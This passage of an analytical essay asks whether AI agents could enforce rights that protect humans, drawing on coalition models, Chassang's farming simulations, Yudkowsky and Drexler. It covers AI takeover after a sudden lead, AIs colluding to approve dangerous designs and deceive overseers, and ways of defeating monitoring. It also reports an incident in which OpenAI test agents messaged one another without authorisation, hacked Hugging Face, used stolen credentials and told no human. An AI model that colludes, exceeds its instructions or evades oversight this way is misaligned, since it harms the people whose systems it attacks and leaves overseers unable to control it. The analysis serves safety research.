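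How much humans ask for matters too. According to the page, AIs would much prefer taking human property to "a joint hallucination" in which primates control almost everything on Earth. This is a strong argument against expecting humans to keep most of the planet, but a weaker one against a smaller claim, such as enough land and energy to live well, because AIs would give up less by respecting it. Even the smaller claim would need someone to defend it, because an agent that places no value on humans would rather not give up even a little for them.

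### What happens if AIs can trust one another

The same page adds that AIs may have ways to cooperate that humans do not. They might inspect one another's minds to check for honesty, or redesign themselves to make their honesty easier to verify. Two AIs might also supervise the building of a third that both trusted. Humans could not safely join in, because they could not tell a fair design from one meant to cheat them.

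Binding promises would remove the fear that protects weaker members in the coalition model. Agent 4 refuses to help agent 5 against agent 3 because it expects agent 5 to turn on it afterward. If agent 5 could prove that it never would, the two could remove agent 3 and share its resources. The balance among the three would collapse, although nobody's power had changed. Even agent 5, the strongest, would be at risk, because agents 3 and 4 could make the same promise to each other and remove it.

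Verifiable promises could also protect the weak, if all the agents bound themselves at once to a rule that covered everyone, including those too weak to matter in any coalition. An agent might want such a rule if it feared being left out of some future coalition. In the group of 3, 4 and 5, every agent has that fear, because any two of them could form a coalition without the third. But the three could relieve their fear by binding themselves to protect only each other, so they would need another reason to want a wider rule, such as uncertainty about their future rank.

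### A sudden lead

All these arguments assume several agents of roughly comparable power. If Anyone Builds It says that one AI could plausibly make a breakthrough instead and use its head start to take control of the world. It calls this "a hard call", but says that a plan that needs several AIs to compete is "not off to a good start".

In the coalition model, an agent becomes dominant when it has more power than all the others combined, so the growth required depends on how many rivals it has. Among three equal agents, one would have to more than double its power while the others stayed the same; among twenty, it would have to increase its power more than nineteenfold. An agent that doubled its power every month would become dominant in just over a month among three, and in a little over four months among twenty. A larger population therefore delays dominance, but only by a few months if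 the leader improves that fast.

Even this assumes that the rivals notice the danger and act together. If they don't, the leader can attack them one at a time and add each one's computers to its own. It then only needs to be stronger than its next victim. It might also have to move before the others catch up, which would make it more likely to attack while its advantage is still uncertain.

A lead might not be so decisive. Rivals can copy or steal a breakthrough, and a new design still needs chips, electricity and factories that take time to build. An attacker may also have to send forces over long distances while defenders stay close to their supplies. These obstacles would slow a leader that had to seize physical territory more than one that could break into its rivals' computers. A rights arrangement would need these obstacles to hold at every breakthrough, not only the first.

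### Why capability scores do not measure power

Public tests give some idea of how evenly AI ability is spread today. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many tests into a single index. Several companies compete near the top of such rankings, followed by models that anyone can download. This looks more like the group of 3, 4 and 5 than one agent facing a crowd of weak ones.

But the scores in such rankings are not the powers in the coalition model. A system that scores 150 on an index is not twice as capable as one that scores 75, and two systems that score 75 each do not add up to one that scores 150. Because the scores can't be added, a ranking can't be used to work out which coalitions would win a conflict. A small lead could be decisive if it allowed one system to find a flaw in everyone else's software first, and a large lead could mean very little if the better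 system had no access to money or machines.

Computing power can also reverse a ranking based on model quality. A company with the second-best model and ten times as many chips can run far more copies than the company with the best model. Models that anyone can download spread ability widely, but running a million copies still takes a data centre. Tests of released models reveal little about systems that companies keep private, where a sudden lead would probably appear first.

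For now, the companies and governments that control the computers hold most of the power and can switch a model off whatever its score. Even if companies are evenly matched, their AI systems might not form a balance of power if those systems began to act for themselves.

The number of agents to balance is also unclear. In a note, If Anyone Builds It treats all copies that work towards the same end as parts of one AI. If three companies each ran a million copies of their own model, and the copies of each model acted together, there would be three agents rather than three million. If the three were equally powerful, one could outweigh the other two by slightly more than doubling its power.

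## How agents could enforce the rules on one another

Suppose a population of AI agents has a rule that forbids the computing centre from the earlier example, which slowly overheats a town. If a few agents build it anyway, the rule protects the town only if others notice the rising temperature, trace it to the machines, and agree that the centre breaks the rule. Enough of them must then penalize the builders, for instance by refusing to trade with them, and the penalty must either deter the builders or drive them out.

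A weakness at any step reduces the threat of punishment. Suppose the builders gain 10 from the centre and lose 30 if the others punish them. They will hold back only if they think the chance of punishment is above one third. If there is a 70 per cent chance each that others notice, that those who notice agree it is a violation, and that enough of them then act, the chance of punishment is about 34 per cent, which is just enough to deter the builders. If the chance of agreement falls to 60 per cent, the chance of punishment falls to 29 per cent, and the builders go ahead.

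The residents are too weak to punish violators themselves, so their safety depends on third-party enforcement, meaning punishment by agents who were not the victims.

### Why punishers need a common classification

In *What is Law?*, Hadfield and Weingast (2012) asked whether a legal order could exist if nobody could compel anyone else. In their model, a seller deals repeatedly with two buyers, who pay in advance. Occasionally the seller can cut costs in a way that makes the goods worthless to one of the buyers. The buyers can punish the seller only by refusing to buy for a while.

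Suppose a seller has two buyers, charges each 10 per period and spends 6 per buyer to deliver properly. It earns 4 from each buyer per period and saves 6 by cheating one of them once. If the seller values next period's income at 90 per cent of today's, a one-period boycott by the victim alone costs it 3.6, which is too little to deter cheating. A boycott by both buyers costs it 7.2, which is enough. Deterrence therefore requires the second buyer to give up a profitable purchase because of an injury to someone else.

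But the buyers may not agree on what counts as an injury. A late delivery may ruin a buyer who keeps no stock but hardly matter to one with a full warehouse. Hadfield and Weingast assume that outsiders cannot work out a buyer's private standard with reasonable effort, so the second buyer cannot tell when to join a boycott. Victims could announce their injuries afterwards, but that does not help a seller avoid injuring them if it cannot predict what they will announce.

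Their solution is an institution that publicly classifies conduct as wrongful or not but has no power to enforce its rulings. Village elders, a merchants' guild or a court could all do this. The buyers and the seller must be able to use its past decisions to predict how it would rule on a new case, and their predictions must match. The buyers then boycott the seller whenever the institution rules against the seller.

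A buyer will join a boycott only if the rulings match its own standard often enough. Suppose the goods are worth 20 to each buyer, and an undeterred seller would cheat each of them in one period out of ten. A buyer who boycotts for one period gives up an expected gain of 8. If the boycott restores deterrence for good, and the rulings cover everything the buyer counts as cheating, it saves the buyer 2 in every later period, which is worth 18 today. The boycott is worthwhile only if the rulings cover at least 44 per cent of what the buyer counts as cheating. This threshold is higher if the buyer doubts that the other buyer will join in.

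This is encouraging because agents with different concepts do not need to share a private idea of harm, as long as they interpret the public rulings the same way, even in unfamiliar cases such as an injury to a merged mind. Otherwise some would punish an act that others would not, and agents could not tell what to avoid.

The rulings also have to match the standards of the agents that enforcement depends on. If they covered 90 per cent of what AI agents consider wrong and 5 per cent of what humans consider wrong, the AI agents would have a good reason to keep enforcing them. Humans would not, but their withdrawal wouldn't matter much if they had little power to punish anyone.

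Hadfield and Weingast argue that the institution must be open, so that anyone with an unusual complaint has a way to get it recognised. They also argue that its rules must be general, impersonal and stable, because otherwise participants could not expect to benefit from them later. Humans living among AI agents would depend heavily on openness, since their complaints might be the unusual ones. Hadfield and Weingast prove that such an order can sustain itself once everyone expects it to, but they leave open how it would arise.

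### Who punishes those who fail to punish

Punishing a violator is a burden on whoever does it, so each agent would prefer to leave it to the others. The population could adopt a second rule that agents must punish anyone who fails to punish, but that rule would need enforcement too, and so would a third rule requiring agents to enforce the second.

In Hadfield and Weingast's model, a buyer who fails to join a boycott reveals that it no longer finds the public rulings useful. The other buyer and the seller conclude that it won't join future boycotts, so the seller starts cheating. A buyer who wants future protection therefore has a reason to join the boycott now, without anyone having to punish it for staying out.

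This works because there are only two buyers and a boycott needs both. In a population of a million, an agent could stay out of a boycott without weakening it much, and would still be protected. The reasoning applies better to a few very strong agents whose cooperation everyone else needs, although the strongest agent may also need protection least.

Agents could instead refuse to deal with anyone whose own rules for choosing partners are too lax. The economist Sylvain Chassang examines this approach mathematically and with language models.

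### The farming game

In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) imagines an economy that AI agents run without human control. Half the agents grow barley and half grow hops. Each round, every barley farmer meets a random hops farmer, and if both agree to trade, each gets beer. Each then decides what share of its beer to send to humans and invests the rest in expansion. Some farms die each round, and the more a farmer has invested, the more likely it is to win the new farms that replace them. A new farm inherits its owner's constitution, a set of principles that guides its decisions.

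In the mathematical version, an agent chooses the share s that maximises log(1 − s) + α log s, where α is the weight it gives to humans. Setting the derivative to zero gives α(1 − s) = s, so:

s = α/(1 + α)

An agent with α = 0 keeps everything, one with α = 1 gives away half, and one with α = 3 gives away three quarters. An agent cannot invest what it gives away, so selection works against generosity.

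Trade is the only means of countering this. Each agent sees its partner's constitution before deciding whether to trade, and if either refuses, neither gets any beer. The agents do not change their behaviour for fear of refusal, as Hadfield and Weingast's seller does. Refusal works by starving farms with bad principles until they disappear. Besides selfish agents, who share nothing and trade with anyone, Chassang compares four types:

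- Altruists share with humans and trade with anyone.
- First-order enforcers share, and trade only with agents that share.
- Recursive enforcers share, and trade only with agents that share and choose their partners as strictly as they do, including by this same rule.
- Pragmatic enforcers follow the recursive rule when they are a large majority and relax it when they are not.

Selfish agents eventually outcompete altruists. If altruists give away half their beer, a selfish farm invests twice as much as an altruist's farm. If new farms replaced all the old ones every round, selfish agents would grow from 1 per cent of the population to a majority in seven rounds.

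First-order enforcers can keep out selfish agents by refusing to trade with them, but they cannot keep out altruists. Altruists share, so enforcers accept them, and they do just as well as enforcers. Altruists can therefore accumulate by chance, and once there are enough of them, selfish agents have partners again. If enforcers also refuse anyone who trades with selfish agents, altruists lose their partners, but newcomers can then ignore the extra rule without losing partners. Chassang proves that the same problem arises however many such rules the agents add, because nobody checks whether newcomers follow the last one.

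The recursive rule has no last step that an agent could drop. An agent that weakens the rule in any way, including by failing to check others, becomes unacceptable to all recursive enforcers. Chassang proves that a population of recursive enforcers is evolutionarily stable, meaning that it resists displacement by rare variants.

### Why recursive enforcement collapses

Recursive enforcers eliminate selfish variants only if the variants are rare. Suppose a fraction u of the farms are selfish and the rest are enforcers, who share a fraction s of their beer. Each type trades only with its own kind, because enforcers refuse selfish partners. On average, a selfish farm invests u and an enforcer's farm invests (1 − s)(1 − u). If enforcers share half their beer and 10 per cent of farms are selfish, selfish farms invest 0.10 and enforcers' farms invest 0.45, so the selfish farms die out. If 40 per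 cent are selfish, selfish farms invest 0.40 and enforcers' farms invest 0.30, so the enforcers die out.

Refusing to trade starves selfish invaders only while their share of the population, u, is below (1 − s)/(2 − s), where s is the fraction of what they make that enforcers give away. If enforcers give away half, this threshold is one third. Above it, refusing starves the enforcers instead, because they have too few partners of their own and still give away half of what they make. Selfish agents can therefore take over once they make up a third of the population, while enforcers need two thirds to take it back.

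In a finite population where new variants keep appearing, this difference decides the long-run result. Chassang considers N farms, with rare changes that are equally likely to turn an enforcer selfish or a selfish agent into an enforcer. The fraction of time the population spends as all enforcers approaches:

(1 − s)ᴺ⁻¹ / [1 + (1 − s)ᴺ⁻¹]

With ten farms and half the beer going to humans, the figure is about 0.2 per cent. It rises to 28 per cent if humans get only a tenth of the beer, but with 100 farms and that same share it falls to about 0.003 per cent.

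If changes are rare, however, recursive enforcers could last far longer than anyone needs them to. By Chassang's formula, (2 − s)^−99, a single selfish newcomer has about a four in a billion billion chance of taking over a group of 100 enforcers who share half. The enforcers are in much more danger when many agents change at once, which could happen if a new design spread quickly or agents revised their principles in response to the same event.

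Pragmatic enforcers avoid the trap by setting their principles aside when they are outnumbered. In one version Chassang calculates, they trade with anyone and share nothing while they are less than 50 per cent of the population. From 50 per cent they refuse to trade with outsiders, from 85 per cent they begin to share, and at 95 per cent they share half. They never invest less than selfish agents, so they don't fall behind them in a bad period.

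Chassang proves that, under suitable thresholds, a population of any size that mixes pragmatic enforcers with selfish agents will, in the long run, consist entirely of pragmatic enforcers at least half the time. With the thresholds above and ten farms, the figure is about 99 per cent, compared with 0.2 per cent for recursive enforcers.

This resilience reduces what humans receive. When pragmatic enforcers make up 90 per cent of the population, they send humans a quarter of their beer, and below 85 per cent they send nothing. Humans might survive a temporary loss of income if they had savings, but if their right not to be killed lapsed, nobody could restore it to the victims after the enforcers regained their majority. A pragmatic rights arrangement would need to keep such protections in force at all times and relax only the duties whose suspension does less harm.

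### What happened when language models played

Chassang also ran the game using an OpenAI language model, gpt-6-luna, to make every decision for 100 farms over 100 rounds. The constitutions were now short lists of principles in English. The altruists' list required them to return at least half of their beer to humans and to avoid rotten seeds. First-order enforcers also had to reject partners who did not commit to returning at least 40 per cent.

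The agents could revise their principles. After each round, every farm had a one in four chance that the model would rewrite one of its principles from scratch, using only that round's results. The model then revised the whole list, adding discoveries such as which seeds grew best. A list could hold at most ten principles, so farming advice could displace commitments to humans.

The pragmatic constitution was less strict than the mathematical one. Under it, agents were to return half their beer if their partner was committed to sharing and 30 per cent otherwise. They had to apply all their trading restrictions only if farms had returned more than 40 per cent on average in the previous round. If the average was lower, a partner only had to return some beer.

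Chassang ran ten simulations from each starting constitution. These are the average results:

| Starting constitution | Share of beer sent to humans | Beer sent to humans | Beer produced | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 13.9% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99.1% |
| First-order enforcer | 21.6% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 91.8% |
| Recursive enforcer | 26.7% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76.3% |
| Pragmatic enforcer | 33.0% | 4,334 | 13,162 | 76.5% |

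Enforcement clearly helped, since first-order enforcers sent humans 44 per cent more beer than altruists. Recursive enforcers sent a larger share of the beer than first-order enforcers but hardly any more in total, because they refused so many trades that production fell by a sixth. Pragmatic enforcers refused about as many trades as recursive ones but sent humans a quarter more beer. With ten runs each, this difference is only borderline significant (p about 0.05).

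None of the constitutions stopped the decline. In the last 20 rounds, the populations that had started as altruists, first-order enforcers or recursive enforcers sent humans only about 6 per cent of their beer. Pragmatic enforcers sent a larger share throughout, but their share fell too. The agents' commitments to humans grew weaker or more conditional, or were replaced by advice about growth and seeds, though few agents became openly selfish.

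Ten runs with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, produced the same ranking of the four constitutions. Pragmatic enforcers also came first in single runs with gpt-5-mini, but recursive enforcers did worse than first-order ones when Chassang changed how the program picked principles to rewrite. The evidence that some enforcement is better than none, and that pragmatic enforcement works best, is therefore stronger than the evidence that recursive enforcement works better than first-order enforcement.

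Chassang made farms die and principles change at high rates to limit the computing the simulations needed, so the speed of the decline is not a forecast. The simulations also don't show how much of the decline came from competition and how much from a language model repeatedly editing a short list. Separating the two would take a version in which investment had no effect on who won the new farms.

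### When the rule benefits its members

In the farming game, an AI population of only sharers grows more slowly than one of only selfish agents, and it gets nothing in return for following the rule. Chassang contrasts this with human groups, where punishing selfish members can make the group more successful. Rules that stop agents from attacking one another could also make an AI population more successful, because agents that don't expect to be attacked can use fewer resources for defence.

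As an invented example, suppose mutual protection raises each agent's output by 20 per cent, and protecting humans as well uses a tenth of that output. Agents under the full rule can then invest 1.08 units each, compared with 1 unit for agents with no rule, so selection now favours the full rule over having none.

But agents whose rule protects only AIs can invest 1.20. Selection therefore favours dropping humans from the rule, even though it no longer favours dropping the rule entirely. Chassang's model fits this part of the problem well, because protecting humans uses the AIs' resources and gives them nothing in return.

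The recursive rule can resist this pressure better when protecting humans takes fewer resources. If agents under the full rule refuse to deal with those who exclude humans, they keep the advantage until the excluders exceed 47 per cent of the population, compared with a third in the game where humans receive half the beer. The first rule that agents adopt also matters, because if it covered only AIs, agents who wanted to include humans would have to make up 53 per cent of the population before their rule started to spread.

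This kind of enforcement depends on agents needing one another. No agent in the game can make beer alone, so refusing to trade is a severe punishment. Chassang acknowledges that a population cannot discipline itself this way if production becomes highly concentrated. An agent with its own mines, power stations and chip factories could ignore a boycott, and the others would need a more dangerous sanction, such as attack.

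### Reading another agent's constitution

The game also requires agents to know one another's principles. Chassang calls this a strong assumption and notes that Anthropic publishes detailed principles for its Claude models, but that it may be hard to check whether those principles guide every important decision.

Deception would undo the recursive rule. An agent that displayed a recursive enforcer's constitution but secretly kept all its beer would find as many partners as an honest enforcer and invest twice as much. It would spread among enforcers as easily as selfish agents spread among altruists.

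Honest agents can also misunderstand one another. Qwen3-8B and gpt-5-mini had trouble interpreting their partners' trading rules, although the rules were in plain English. Chassang therefore summarised the relevant points for them, which were simple ones such as whether the partner promised to return beer and what percentage. A commitment not to harm persons would be much harder to summarise, and whoever wrote the summary would have to decide what counted as harm.

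In each simulation, a single language model made the decisions for every farm. The agents had different principles but interpreted them with the same concepts. The results therefore do not show whether agents with different concepts could enforce a rule on one another. The public institution in Hadfield and Weingast's model might help such agents by classifying constitutions as well as conduct, but they would still have to interpret its rulings the same way.

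Chassang suggests that agents could judge partners by their actions instead of their stated principles. This would make lying harder, but an observer sees only some of an agent's actions and may misread those.

### Selection against costly rules

Selection can defeat a rule when information is even slightly imperfect, according to *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024). The paper studies an economy in which firms use machines to make more machines and goods for humans. Each machine's software determines how to divide its output between the two, and the machine copies that software onto every machine it makes. Humans still decide how much electricity each machine gets. Humans do best when each machine makes one replacement for itself and devotes the rest of its output to goods.

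If buyers understand the software perfectly, prices can keep this arrangement stable. A machine that makes too many copies of itself fetches a low price, so firms give it less electricity, and its kind dies out. But if buyers cannot tell machines apart, one that makes extra copies gets as much electricity as any other, and its kind spreads until the economy makes only machines and humans get nothing.

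Ely and Szentes find that if the buyers' information is even slightly imperfect, the result is far from the one with perfect information. The only stable outcome is then the one in which humans get nothing.

This happens because very small deviations are hard to detect. Halving a machine's excess copying halves its reproductive advantage but reduces the penalty from prices by more than half. Suppose an excess of x brings an advantage of x and a penalty of 50x². At an excess of 10 per cent, the advantage is 0.1 and the penalty is 0.5, so the machine dies out. At 1 per cent, the advantage is 0.01 and the penalty is 0.005, so it spreads. Better monitoring lowers the excess below which a machine can spread, but never to zero, and once the new type is common, a slightly more selfish one can spread.

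Buyers could catch copying errors by checking that each machine's software matched an approved version bit for bit. They would not need to understand what the software did. But agents that learn or redesign themselves would never match their earlier versions.

Rules that tolerate small shortfalls have a similar weakness. The first-order enforcers in Chassang's simulations had to return at least 50 per cent of their beer but accepted partners who promised 40. A farm that returned 40 per cent could keep all its partners and invest a fifth more than one that returned 50. A rights arrangement needs some tolerance because every agent affects others slightly, but agents that go right up to the limit will tend to do better than those that stay safely within it.

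Dan Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition would favour AI systems with undesirable traits. *The Selfish Machine* replies that humans can deliberately choose which systems to keep, as breeders do with animals, and may select for obedience and against aggression even in a ruthless market. But it accepts Hendrycks's conclusion for AIs that reproduce without human supervision. A rights arrangement is meant to work under those conditions, so the agents would have to do the selecting themselves.

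### Identity, records and sanctions

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 describe institutions that could help agents enforce rules on one another. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues propose sandbox economies that would rely partly on reputation. Reputation can deter an agent only if the agent cannot escape a bad record by returning under a new name, so these economies need reliable identities and records that agents cannot alter.

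Ruan (2026) gives a more detailed design in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*. Ruan objects that a single AI agent today often plans a task, carries it out and judges the result. The design divides these functions as a constitution divides the powers of a state. One body sets the rules for a task, a second carries it out, and a third checks the result before anyone can use it.

Each agent would have a cryptographic identity tied to the hardware it runs on. A log that agents could add to but not edit would record their actions. Agents would put down a deposit that they would lose if they broke the rules, and the system could suspend their payments. Disputes would go to a judicial body whose procedures run partly on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain.

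This would make violations easier to notice and trace. The log could show which agents built the computing centre and how much heat it gave off, but someone would still have to decide whether overheating a town was wrong. The size of the deposit also limits how well the system can deter violations. If agents expect a 50% chance of losing a deposit of 100 for breaking a rule, and they risk no other penalty, they will still break it whenever they gain more than 50. A very strong agent might treat the deposit as a fee and break the rule anyway.

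Ruan supports the design with studies of how agents fail without such institutions, including a simulated economy in which 31.4 per cent of agents became deceptive during crises. Those failures are a reason to want enforcement, but not evidence that this form of it would work. Ruan applies the design to payments between countries, but only in a worked example on paper. The proposal comes from the NetX Foundation, whose technology and digital token the design uses, and has not been peer reviewed.

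Rules can also give agents duties they cannot carry out. *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability* (Marino, Sileno and colleagues, 2026) offers a formal method for finding such mismatches before a system goes into use. In the paper's example, an owner gives goods to a broker to sell. If the broker goes bankrupt, it loses the authority to sell the goods but can still physically do so. If a creditor then seizes them, the broker still has a duty to sell them but no longer can. A rights arrangement could fail in the same ways, for instance by making an agent responsible for stopping the computing centre without giving it access to the power supply. Marino and colleagues demonstrate the method on the broker example, which does not test how AI agents would respond to the rules.

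Experiments with large populations are still at an early stage. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) argue that a real society of AI agents needs individual goals, rules with consequences, autonomy and a large population that interacts over time, and that no existing system has all four. One simulation they discuss had 10,000 agents, but its designers gave the agents cooperative goals and fixed the rules in advance. So it could not show whether agents with conflicting goals would enforce rules on one another, or whether they would keep enforcing them when they could gain by changing the rules.

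## Whether AI agents would restrain one another or combine

Agents that can agree on a rule and enforce it can also agree to deceive the people who rely on them. Writers on AI safety use the term collusion for cooperation among AI agents against the rules or against humans. Upholding one another's rights takes many of the same abilities as colluding, such as keeping promises and predicting what others will do. Agents that cooperate well might therefore restrain an agent that threatens humans, or they might join it.

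### The case that capable agents would act as one

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky claims that any system of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably behave as a single agent, even if people think they are playing the agents off against each other. He imagines humans asking one AI to check another's designs for tiny machines. The designer secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, and the checker secretly wants to fill it with paperclips. The designer could commit to giving half the universe to any checker that approves a dangerous design. If the checker could verify that commitment by reasoning about the designer's code, it would have a reason to approve the design, and the two would never need to discuss the plan.

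Suppose the checker gains 1 by reporting the design, because humans then keep using the checker. If it stays silent, it gets half the universe, which it values at 50, if the plan succeeds, and nothing if the plan fails. It then does better by staying silent whenever it thinks the plan has more than a 2 per cent chance of success. If humans could raise the reward for reporting to 10, that threshold would rise to 20 per cent.

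The simplest program that can make such a commitment cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Each copy checks that the other's code matches its own, which guarantees that both will cooperate. Programs that differ have a harder problem, because each has to predict what the other will predict about it, and so on without end. Researchers have written short programs that avoid this loop by searching for a proof that the other program will cooperate. Nobody can yet prove anything comparable about a large neural network. Yudkowsky doesn't think agents would need certainty, though, because each could consider the range of minds the other might have and cooperate if enough of them would cooperate in return.

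AIs with different goals can gain by working together at first, even if each would like the whole universe for itself. Suppose two AIs each value control of the universe at 1 and every other outcome at 0, and humans will switch both off unless the AIs act. If they overthrow the humans and toss a coin for the universe, each has an expected value of 0.5, compared with 0 if they are switched off. They would be indifferent between these options only if their goals were exact opposites, so that each lost as much from the other's victory as it gained from its own. Yudkowsky doubts that people could build such a pair with present methods, because they have too little control over a trained network's goals.

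This example assumes that the two AIs ally against the humans. One of them could instead ally with the humans against the other, and nothing about their goals makes that less likely. Yudkowsky's argument therefore depends on his claim that AIs can verify one another's promises while humans cannot. He accepts that he has no formal proof, that some possible groups of superintelligences would betray each other, and that people might keep weaker systems from cooperating. But he doubts that these weaker systems could do anything useful enough to protect the world from stronger ones built soon afterwards.

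### Merging and joint successors

Another weakness of the coin toss is that the loser has no reason to accept the result. Two AIs that foresee a fight over resources might prefer to merge into one agent. Suppose they have 100 units of resources in total and a war would destroy 40. If the weaker AI has a 30 per cent chance of winning what is left, it can expect 18 units from the war and the stronger can expect 42. A merged agent that devoted 30 units to the weaker one's goals and 70 to the stronger one's would leave both better off.

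Two AI agents could also build a joint successor that both trust, a possibility that *If Anyone Builds It* raises. In a second version of Yudkowsky's example, the designer hides code in its design for a new superintelligence that will divide the universe between the designer and the checker.

To merge, AIs would have to know how to build an AI that reliably pursues the goals they give it, which is the alignment problem that humans have not solved. AIs with simple goals might solve it sooner than AIs with complicated ones. That would be bad for humans, since an AI that cared about them would probably have complicated goals and might have to wait while others merged and grew stronger.

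A merger need not be fatal to humans. If one of 20 equal partners valued human survival, it might get the others to agree to it, because sparing humans could use far less than a twentieth of their joint resources. Partners that each cared about humans in a slightly wrong way might also correct one another. If one wanted to remove pleasure from human life and another wanted to increase it without limit, their natural compromise would be to leave it unchanged. But human safety would then depend on what some of the partners valued. The rights arrangement was supposed to avoid that dependence, and it would lose its basis once there were no longer many individuals who feared one another.

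### Drexler's conditions, and what copies do to them

The engineer Eric Drexler argued in *Applying Superintelligence Without Collusion* (2022) that people can prevent collusion by design. He takes the opposing view to be that AI systems could collude successfully under every possible arrangement. Some arrangements that prevent collusion would be enough to refute that view, even if similar arrangements fail to prevent it. His critics reply that developers have to choose an arrangement that will probably work, so it matters how many arrangements fail.

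Drexler returned to the subject in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, where he asked what would make collusion a losing strategy even for an entirely self-interested superintelligence. He focused on "oracles", systems that answer questions without pursuing goals of their own, and concluded that people can easily avoid collusion among them.

One of Drexler's conditions is that the systems should differ from one another. Suppose 20 AIs check a dangerous design and each has a 10 per cent chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 88 per cent. If they are copies of one model that see the same evidence and always decide alike, the chance is still 10 per cent, however many there are. Drexler accepts this and says that for some purposes people should count several copies as a single source of information.

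Developers can give agents different roles so that they have a reason to expose one another. A critic that gains by finding faults in a plan has less reason to protect the system that proposed it. Developers can also give copies of the same model opposing roles through instructions or rewards, but a copy might still treat another copy's success as its own. Whether it does depends on how it makes decisions, and developers do not know how to make a model treat a copy of itself as it would an unrelated system.

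Drexler would also limit communication so that agents cannot share the new information a joint plan requires. Such limits are difficult to impose when companies deploy agents on the open internet. They also do less to prevent copies of an agent from coordinating, because each copy can often predict what another would do from what it would do itself.

Coordination is also harder for systems that have learned different things. But developers train the strongest language models on much of the text people have written, so even models from rival companies have a lot in common. Copies of a model have learned the same things, except what each has seen since it started running.

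Copies are less of a problem for another of Drexler's safeguards, saving a system's state and running it again with different inputs. An agent that might be in a rerun can't tell whether deceiving its overseers would achieve anything or only expose it. Tests of one copy are also good evidence about the others. Developers can also deny the agents a shared clock so that they can't time their actions together.

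These safeguards would remove much of what a rights arrangement needs. mishka's agents have to exchange news of violations, remember who committed them, and last long enough to care about their future rank. Short-lived oracles that cannot talk to each other would struggle to conspire, but they couldn't organise a boycott either. Differing designs and roles might help both to prevent collusion and to support mutual enforcement.

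### What agents did in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to measure how well its models could exploit security flaws. It intended each agent to work alone on its own task, but some found a way to exchange messages, and many of those broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk and Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the main unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 agents joined the attack.

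Many of the other 500 or so agents had probably stopped running before the attack began, rather than refusing to join it. Of the 533 agents that were active on the board when it began and had been there for at least four hours, more than 90 per cent joined. Wijk and colleagues studied only agents that had taken part in the board, so their figures do not show how many others saw the board and stayed away, or never found it.

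About 95 per cent of the participants were copies of one internal research model, and about 5 per cent were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the internal model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so the group lacked the large differences in ability that the rights proposal is about.

Training may also have taught the agents to combine. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents had been leaving each other notes since May, and the internal model had access to an unintended message board during training. One OpenAI researcher told Wijk and colleagues that developers had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases. The investigators did not examine how much this explained what happened.

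The agents mostly knew that they were exceeding their instructions. In samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found that agents often said so, and found none that thought the attack was part of its task. One agent reasoned that the attack was out of scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." By "impossible" it meant that its task could not be completed in the permitted way, which was true of many tasks in the test.

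A few agents did hold back. One called the activity malicious and decided to avoid it. Another kept using stolen access but would not shut down or delete Hugging Face's machines. A third wanted to email the owner of a private dataset and asked the board for consent. A fourth vetoed the email because it would manipulate a real person, and the third agent obeyed.

This veto is the closest thing in the incident to a rights arrangement that covers humans. One agent objected on behalf of an outsider who could offer it nothing, and another agent gave up a useful step as a result. But the objecting agent had found and shared the stolen credentials that others used, and the attack continued. Wijk and colleagues found that ethical concerns rarely changed what agents did.

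No agent reported the attack to a human. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered reporting unwanted activity by others. Some decided it was not their job, and others saw no way to reach a human but did not look for one. Some raised their concerns on the message board instead, treating the other agents as the proper authority.

If each of 1,200 agents had had an independent one in 400 chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report would have been about 95 per cent. Their silence suggests that each agent's chance was lower than that, or that they decided alike. It does not show what they would have done if OpenAI had given them an easy way to report, or a reward for using it. Drexler's argument assumes that designers would supply such incentives.

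### Rules the agents kept among themselves

The agents restrained one another more readily when their own projects were at stake. They named owners for shared tasks and used "hold" and "veto" messages to stop others from interfering. In one case, an agent needed to replace a file that belonged to an absent teammate. It looked up how long others had waited in a similar situation, announced a countdown, and replaced the file only when nobody objected. When the owner returned, it thanked the agent and left it in charge.

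They did not always manage this well. One agent proposed a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it. Another complained that someone had changed its work despite a hold.

After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign messages with cryptographic keys, so that others could check that a message came from the holder of a particular key. At least 19 agents published keys by 13 July, and they sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent relied on a signature without checking it. Even a valid signature does not show whether the sender is honest, so signing falls far short of agents reading each other's code in the way Yudkowsky describes.

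Copies seem to have needed less communication, as we would expect from the argument about Drexler's conditions. Agents often understood messages that seemed to contain too little information, and Wijk and colleagues suggest this was because they were the same or similar models working on similar tasks. Two agents appear to have invented personal mailboxes independently within about five hours.

Agents rarely made explicit trades for their help, and Wijk and colleagues noticed none that took advantage of others' work without contributing. Some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances so that others could learn from the results. One agreed to such an experiment, tried to delay it, and then decided to go ahead after another agent pressed it to keep its promise.

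This willingness to sacrifice themselves counts against mishka's argument, which relies on agents that want to protect their own future. But many of the volunteers believed they had already lost any chance of success, or had little time left to run. They were also short-lived and had nothing to save for, and an agent with property and an indefinite future might bargain harder.

The attack faded because a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at about the same time early on 12 July, not because they decided to end it. The investigators do not know why the agents stopped running, but they suspect an outside process. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day.

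### A model that reviewed copies of itself

The investigation was also a small test of whether agents would expose other agents running the same model. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack.

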